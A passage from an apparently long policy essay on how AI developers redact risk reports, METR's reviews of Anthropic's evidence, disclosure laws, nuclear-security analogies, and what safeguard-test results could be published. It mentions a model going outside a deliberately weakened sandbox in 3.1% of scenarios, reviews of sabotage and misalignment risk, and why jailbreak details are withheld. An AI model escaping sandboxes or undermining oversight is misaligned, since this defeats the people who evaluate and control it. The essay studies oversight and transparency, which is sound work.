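Anthropic has let outsiders compare the full text of its risk reports with the public versions. In its report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic said it removed text that could increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". An internal "Stress-Testing Team", other technical employees and some outside reviewers could read the full text, and Anthropic promised to ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate.

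METR first did this in October 2025, when it read both the full and redacted versions of a pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models (METR, 2025). It asked for more evidence and found the redactions justified on balance. This helps readers who can't see the missing text, although they have to take METR's verdict on trust.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it found several of the supporting claims weak and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Its agreement therefore rested partly on publicly visible evidence, which is not available for a model that a company uses only internally.

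The review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report exposed a larger problem, which is that a report can leave out most of its evidence without redacting anything. METR (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on in the section about automated research, which covers the danger that AI speeds up AI development beyond anyone's control. Yet that section relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low".

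In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions.

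METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much faster the company was improving its models. It covers the pace of research rather than safeguards, but it is the clearest case so far of a published conclusion based on withheld evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

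The table compares this assessment with the two model evaluations described above. For Mythos 5.2, the entries on withheld material are about the August risk report, which set the "low" rating that the new system card kept.

| | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2 | METR on GPT-5 | METR on Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Low misalignment risk | Catastrophic risk unlikely | Progress about twice as fast as before |
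| Criterion | Could misaligned behaviour cause serious harm? | Could the model do catastrophic harm on its own? | Rate of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Test conditions | Included a deliberately weakened sandbox | Tests of the model, plus assurances from OpenAI | Internal scores, training data and interviews, but no direct use of unreleased models |
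| Example of a figure | Went outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes | 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Withheld | Parts of the August risk report | Checklist wording, reasoning extracts, context | Most of the most informative evidence |
| Stated reason | Misuse or commercial sensitivity | Confidential information from OpenAI | Could speed up other developers |
| Who saw more | Anthropic staff and outside reviewers, including METR | METR and OpenAI | METR and Anthropic |

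The published evidence on Anthropic's research is not very precise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on a consultancy's website, reports that METR's main estimate of 1.9 had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's confidence in "about twice" must therefore come partly from what readers cannot see, and it told them they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". News reports tend to drop such qualifications. The summary at the top of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is developing AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks.

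Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to develop AI faster. That is a good reason for secrecy if faster AI development is dangerous. But a company would want to keep such details from its competitors even if there were no danger, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

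Through its access, METR found one detail that no reader of the public report could have found. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI had sped up the company's research by a factor of less than two. The private version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

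The public sentence was defensible as a best guess, but Anthropic had left out its own doubt, which was important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The value of these reviews also depends on who controls publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. But a veto makes the published reviews hard to interpret as a group, because a harsh one might never have appeared. Under the terms of the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information,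 and METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with the same kind of statement, that except where the text notes otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions.

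### What the rules let a company remove

METR's access depends on agreements that a company could decline to renew. The law requires less than these agreements do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

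| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company may remove | What it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | Largely the same grounds, after amendments in 2026 | Whatever would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Must it explain the removal? | Yes, its character and justification, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Largely as in California | No such duty towards the public |
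| Who has the full text? | The company, for five years | The company | The company and the EU's AI Office |

The Californian and European rules benefit different readers. In California, the public at least learns that something has been withheld and roughly why. But the company itself decides whether a redaction is necessary, and no official routinely receives the full text. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but it would be difficult to suspect an unjustified redaction without seeing the redacted text.

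Under the EU code, the AI Office receives a full report on each model, without redactions unless national-security law requires them. The public may get very little, because companies that sign the code promise to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the most serious risks. New York's legislature first passed a version of its act that was closer to the EU code and would have let the attorney general read a developer's complete safety protocol on request. The amendments then moved the act towards California's approach.

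California's law requires companies to explain redactions, but a company can leave a test out of the required summary of its risk assessments without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission. This gap is probably more important than any of the listed exemptions. Anthropic's February section on automated research shows how much can be left out this way. Its test suites are unpublished, but it has no redactions for METR to comment on.

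How much an explanation must contain is also open to interpretation. The contents page of an earlier Anthropic risk report lists an appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that it exists but not what it covers. Even the subject may have been sensitive, since METR found that some of the November redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

### How much detail a reader needs

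None of these rules specifies which facts about a test a reader needs in order to judge it. A group of researchers tried to settle this for chemical and biological tests in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues' *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard with a three-page template. Among other things, it asks developers to report:

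- what a test measures and how that relates to a real threat
- how they graded the answers
- which version of the model they tested, and how hard they tried to bring out its abilities
- how uncertain the scores are, and how people did on the same test
- what result would have changed their conclusion.

Mowshowitz found the last item missing for Mythos 5.2. A developer can usually supply it without publishing any dangerous questions or answers.

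The standard would also have helped with a dispute in Congress. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents involving its models in 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked for details and then complained that the company had not fully answered. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. If most of those runs gave a model no opportunity to misbehave, the rate among the runs that did was much higher. Casar's office still wanted to know which models, period and kinds of test the runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

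STREAM covers tests of what a model can do. Reports on safeguard tests need other facts, such as how skilled the testers were, how long they had, what counted as a success, and whether the company fixed what they found. Some of these are more sensitive, because the time a skilled tester needed is also an estimate of the time an attacker would need. Anthropic's comparison with its bug bounty avoids giving attackers that estimate, but it also leaves out how strong the filters are.

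In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that trusted auditors can make up for missing public evidence. Cotra argues that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Without these, an auditor's verdict is one more expert opinion, and other researchers cannot improve on it if they cannot see the reasons behind it.

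Her argument is strongest for misalignment, where the methods themselves are disputed. It applies less to questions such as whether the filters were running on 133 million chats. An auditor with access to the records could answer that with some confidence, and the public would not need to see the records to use the answer.

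## What the nuclear experience suggests for verdicts on AI safeguards

### Earlier comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Many concern weapons, arms races and treaties, but one group deals with domestic safety regulation, which is closer to the NRC's work. Some of the works discuss secrecy, including whether it can keep a technology from rivals and whether it damages trust and the quality of decisions. Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where it fails, because learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

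The closest comparison is *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from RAND, a US research organisation. It covers how US authorities and industry bodies enforce security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and what AI developers might learn from them. The researchers could not say which approach produced the best security, because too little data on the regulated organisations' performance was public. The NRC's secrecy is presumably part of the reason for nuclear plants, so the 2004 decision also made it harder for other industries to learn from the nuclear industry.

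A brief search turned up no work that draws lessons for AI from the withheld findings themselves.

### Criteria that readers can look up

A grade is informative only if its criteria are public and stay the same long enough for comparisons. Of the two plants with broken backup power for their security systems, one got a Yellow and the other a Green under the NRC's old rules, but both would get a White under the current ones. Anyone comparing a plant's colours from before and after July 2026 has to know that the rules changed.

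The NRC's colours mean the same thing at every plant on a given day, but two AI companies could both call their security adequate and mean quite different things. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft based their security frameworks on different outside standards, and that developers also differ in how they measure a model's abilities and when they require stronger protection.

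Keeping criteria stable has a drawback, though, and it is probably greater for AI. Nuclear engineers have an agreed measure of accident risk, the expected frequency of core damage. AI has no equivalent, as *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out. Criteria fixed today might soon be testing for outdated attacks. The US government, for example, left its cybersecurity guidance for high-risk chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade, and some plants no longer found it relevant, according to Mitch and colleagues.

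The NRC tested its new grid on 35 old findings. An AI developer that changes its criteria could similarly regrade its previous model under the new ones and publish both results. Readers could then see how much of a change from "very low" to "low" came from the model and how much from the new definition.

Regrading would not stop companies from designing safeguards to satisfy the published criteria and little else. The LessWrong essay warns that predictable reporting requirements are the easiest to game. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing what counts as a failure while keeping the test questions secret, as an exam board does.

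### What a pass is worth

Readers learn little from a verdict if nearly every result is a pass. All the coloured findings at plants in 2025 were Green, and so were the findings from all eight mock attacks that the NRC rated ineffective between 2018 and 2025.

The mock attacks used to be far more informative. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that guards at 27 of the 57 had failed to stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown. Because the results were so evenly split, each one carried almost a full bit of information. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC, writes that security has improved significantly since then and that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants now fail each year.

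A pass is less reassuring the more often inadequate safeguards also pass. In an invented example, someone believes, before testing, that a company's safeguard has a 70 per cent chance of being adequate. The test passes 95 per cent of adequate safeguards. A strict version passes 20 per cent of inadequate ones, and a lenient version passes 80 per cent.

| Invented figures | Strict test | Lenient test |
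|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguard is adequate and passes | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% | 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5% |
| Chance that it is inadequate and passes | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% | 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% |
| Total chance of a pass | 72.5% | 90.5% |
| Belief that it is adequate after a pass | 66.5 ÷ 72.5 = about 92% | 66.5 ÷ 90.5 = about 73% |
| Belief that it is adequate after a failure | about 13% | about 37% |

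Passing a strict test is good evidence that a safeguard works, but passing a lenient one is very little evidence, although failing it would still be alarming. If a company announces only that its safeguard passed, readers can't tell how strict the test was.

Publishing the overall pass rate would help, but readers still could not tell how strict the test was or what share of safeguards were adequate. A pass rate of 90.5 per cent could come from the lenient test with 70 per cent of safeguards adequate, or from the strict test with 94 per cent adequate. Readers of the NRC's totals face the same difficulty when the number of findings falls.

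AI developers can get around this problem in a way that plant operators mostly can't. They can run the test on a safeguard they know to be bad, for instance by switching off a filter on a copy of the model, and see whether the testers notice. A nuclear plant can't safely disable its alarms for weeks to run the same check on its inspectors. If developers do this often enough, they can directly estimate the figure that is 20 per cent in one column and 80 in the other. The estimate would probably make the test look better than it is, because a missing filter is easier to spot than a subtle flaw.

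Every published AI verdict might also be a pass for an innocent reason. A responsible developer keeps improving a safeguard until it passes and doesn't release the model before then, so the public never sees the failures. Even a very demanding test could therefore produce a perfect public record.

But retesting can also weaken the evidence. Suppose the company runs the strict test three times without improving the safeguard, and announces any pass. If the three results are independent, an inadequate safeguard now has a 49 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³), and the announcement should raise belief that the safeguard is adequate only to about 83 per cent. Readers therefore need to know how many times the company ran the test and what it changed between attempts.

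### Releasing details after a repair

Details of a weakness are much less dangerous once someone has fixed it, unless the same weakness still exists elsewhere. The NRC's staff relied on that exception in 2005.

Shared flaws are a bigger concern for AI than for nuclear plants. Two nuclear plants may share a guard contractor and a training manual, but they have different buildings and terrain. A single AI model can serve millions of people through many products, and its successor may inherit its flaws. Some jailbreaks also work on models from several companies. How often this happens is unclear and probably depends on the kind of flaw. A misleading way of phrasing a request seems more likely to work on other companies' models than an exploit for a bug in one company's filtering software.

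Checking whether others share a weakness is much easier for AI models than for nuclear plants. Someone who has found a jailbreak can try it on other companies' public models in an afternoon, whereas the NRC would have to look for a weakness plant by plant. A sensible rule would be to warn the other developers privately, test their current models, and publish the details when the jailbreak no longer works on them.

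It is also harder to tell when an AI flaw has been repaired. Replacing a broken fence closes the gap, but blocking one jailbreak may leave rewordings that still work, so the developer would need to retest with variations before calling the flaw fixed. A developer also cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a rule of publishing findings only after repair could mean never publishing them for those models.

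### Someone who has read everything

Someone independent should read the full record and say publicly whether the summary is fair. In 2008 the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) proposed a panel with security clearances to do this, but the NRC never set it up. A later UCS report, *The NRC and Nuclear Power Safety in 2014*, describes hundreds of documents on fire protection and emergency planning that the NRC had withheld, though no plant owner had asked it to. When the agency released them after repeated freedom-of-information requests, it had blacked out only personal information. These were safety documents, and security findings surely contain more that deserves protection. Still, a reader with clearance could have reported the excessive withholding without revealing what the documents said.

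AI developers are ahead of the NRC here, since METR has already read the unredacted versions of several Anthropic reports and published its opinion. But METR's reviews lack the mix of opposing interests that UCS wanted on its panel.

That mixture would be harder to assemble for AI. A nuclear company gains little from learning where another posts its guards, but an employee of a rival AI developer could gain a great deal from reading how Anthropic trains its models. The seat that UCS reserved for industry would therefore have to go to someone else, perhaps a security specialist whom Anthropic trusts. The panel could still include a campaigner and a state official.

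A more basic limitation is that an outside reader can judge only what is in the record, and Anthropic's switched-off filters were not in it. According to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, even bank supervisors with sweeping powers rely on the banks to gather and sort most of what they read, because there is far too much material for supervisors to do this themselves. An outside reader's letter would be more useful if the reader listed what they had asked for and not received, and stated whether anyone had checked the systems directly.

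### Who does the grading

The grader's independence matters more when the evidence is secret, because other people cannot correct a generous grade. A developer that picks its own test has an obvious temptation to pick a lenient one. In the invented example, choosing the lenient test raises the chance of a pass from 72.5 to 90.5 per cent, and the public cannot tell from a pass which test was used.

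Other industries offer some evidence on self-grading. Mitch and colleagues describe how the US Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication, and the department later required outside assessments for many contractors. The US health department found widespread failures when it began auditing a sample of the organisations that hold patient records. Both sets of rules were fairly specific. Self-grading is likely to be less reliable for AI safeguards, because judging whether a safeguard is adequate leaves more room for wishful thinking.

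The NRC is a regulator with inspectors stationed at the plants and the power to shut them down, but its independence has been under pressure for decades. The mock attacks are the clearest case. According to Lyman, the industry was embarrassed by the failures of the 1990s and pressed the NRC to end the tests, which it did in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led them, formally objected. The dissenters went to the press, and the NRC brought the tests back. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched, which Orrik called "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". The NRC was about to adopt this proposal when the September 2001 attacks made it politically impossible.

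The commissioners' April 2026 decision to observe a single licensee-run exercise after 2028 is close to that old proposal. Lyman writes that the NRC's staff had not offered this option, and the staff paper supports him. The staff warned that even their own milder plan might make people see the agency's oversight as less direct.

The NRC keeps its right to approve scenarios for now, and on 2 April the commissioners ordered staff in writing to adjust oversight promptly if licensees' performance declined significantly. But without the old exercise ratings, outsiders will struggle to see a decline or check whether staff responded.

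The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also faces political pressure. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* argues that executive orders in 2025 weakened the agency by giving the White House budget office a role in its rule-making and imposing shorter licensing deadlines. Licensing deadlines don't change the colour of a security finding, but a government that creates an independent grader for AI could later weaken it in similar ways. If the evidence is secret, the public may not notice any effect on the grades.

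Several people have proposed outside graders for AI:

- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework in which a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.
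- Leicht, in *Send Them In*, wants people from an outside organisation working inside the laboratories permanently, with access to internal messages, logs and executives, because the critical decisions may come long before a model's release.
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

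The cost need not be prohibitive. The LessWrong essay reports that the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014, and that three to six US companies are at the AI frontier. Giving each of those AI companies a team of the same size would take 45 to 120 people.

It is less certain that such people would grade better than the developers do. NRC inspectors apply long-established rules to equipment that outsiders understand well. Much of the knowledge about how frontier models behave is inside the companies that build them, so an independent grader could be impartial and still wrong. Evaluators who work in a company's offices may also start to share its outlook or hope for a job there. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* treats this loss of independence as the one problem that close supervision makes worse, because supervisors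 have so much discretion. Public criteria would limit that discretion somewhat and make a former colleague's generous grade easier to spot.

### The case for keeping details secret

The argument for withholding details is stronger for many AI safeguards than it was for nuclear plants. Attackers at a plant need weapons, people and a plan, they risk their lives, and they probably get one attempt. Someone attacking a chatbot's filters can try thousands of prompts from home under several accounts, and risks only losing the accounts. An attacker who learns that a plant's fence is weak still has nearly all the work to do, whereas using a working jailbreak may take only copying and pasting, and anyone who receives it can pass it on.

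However, secrecy is less effective when safeguards are easy to probe. Hiding a flaw gains the company very little if an amateur could find it in an hour, but publishing a method that took a team of experts two months to find saves every attacker that work. The benefit of withholding therefore depends on how hard the flaw was to find, and a blanket rule to publish or to withhold will be wrong for many flaws.

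People outside the company can also probe the model. Nobody may lawfully test a nuclear plant's guards on their own initiative, so the public had to take the NRC's grades on trust. If a company says its filters are strong and an outsider then publicly defeats them, everyone has evidence about how reliable the company's verdict is. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which compares debates about openness in computer security and in AI, lists contributions from the wider community among the main parallels between the two fields.

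This check can show that a filter has a weakness, but not that it has none. A month with no reported successful attacks may mean only that nobody skilled was trying, or that whoever succeeded kept it secret. Outsiders also can't test a model that the company uses only internally, its monitoring of its own AI agents, or the security that protects the model from theft. For those safeguards, much as with security at a nuclear plant, the public has to rely on the people allowed to inspect them.

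### What a developer could publish

A company can disclose a lot about a test without describing any weakness. The NRC already does some of this in its annual totals. Its online *Findings Search* also lets people sort findings by plant and year, but shows only the two-level rating for security findings. For an AI safeguard, seven items would cover most of what a reader needs.

| Item | What to publish | What to hold back |
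|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which model, version and safeguards the test covered, and which it left out | The layout of the defences |
| Criteria | What counted as a pass, fixed before the test, and any change since the last one | The test questions |
| Tester | Who ran the test, who paid, and who could veto publication | Names of individuals, if they need protection |
| Effort | Total hours, the testers' level of skill and the access they had | How long the first successful attack took |
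| Share of passes | Passes out of all attempts, including failures before a repair | Which attacks worked |
| Date | When the test took place and when the company last changed the safeguard | Nothing |
| Repair status | How many serious flaws the company has fixed and retested | Which flaws remain open |

Total testing effort and the share of passes are the items most likely to distinguish a strict test from a lenient one. A safeguard that withstood 2,000 hours of work by specialists deserves more trust than one that withstood an afternoon of it. Results on deliberately weakened safeguards would show even better how strict a test is, and an attacker would learn almost nothing from them about the real safeguards.

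Repair status is the most sensitive item. If a company stays silent until it has finished a repair, its silence can signal that the repair is unfinished, as a missing NRC cover letter can. AI developers can avoid this by publishing on fixed dates, whether or not repairs are finished, and by reporting combined totals for all their safeguards.

They would also need to check what readers can deduce by combining the figures, as people can use the NRC's public Action Matrix to infer its hidden colours. An attacker learns little from "one failure in 40 tests". But if the company also publishes results by category, and only one safeguard protects against questions about nerve agents, an attacker who sees a single failure in that row knows which safeguard to target.
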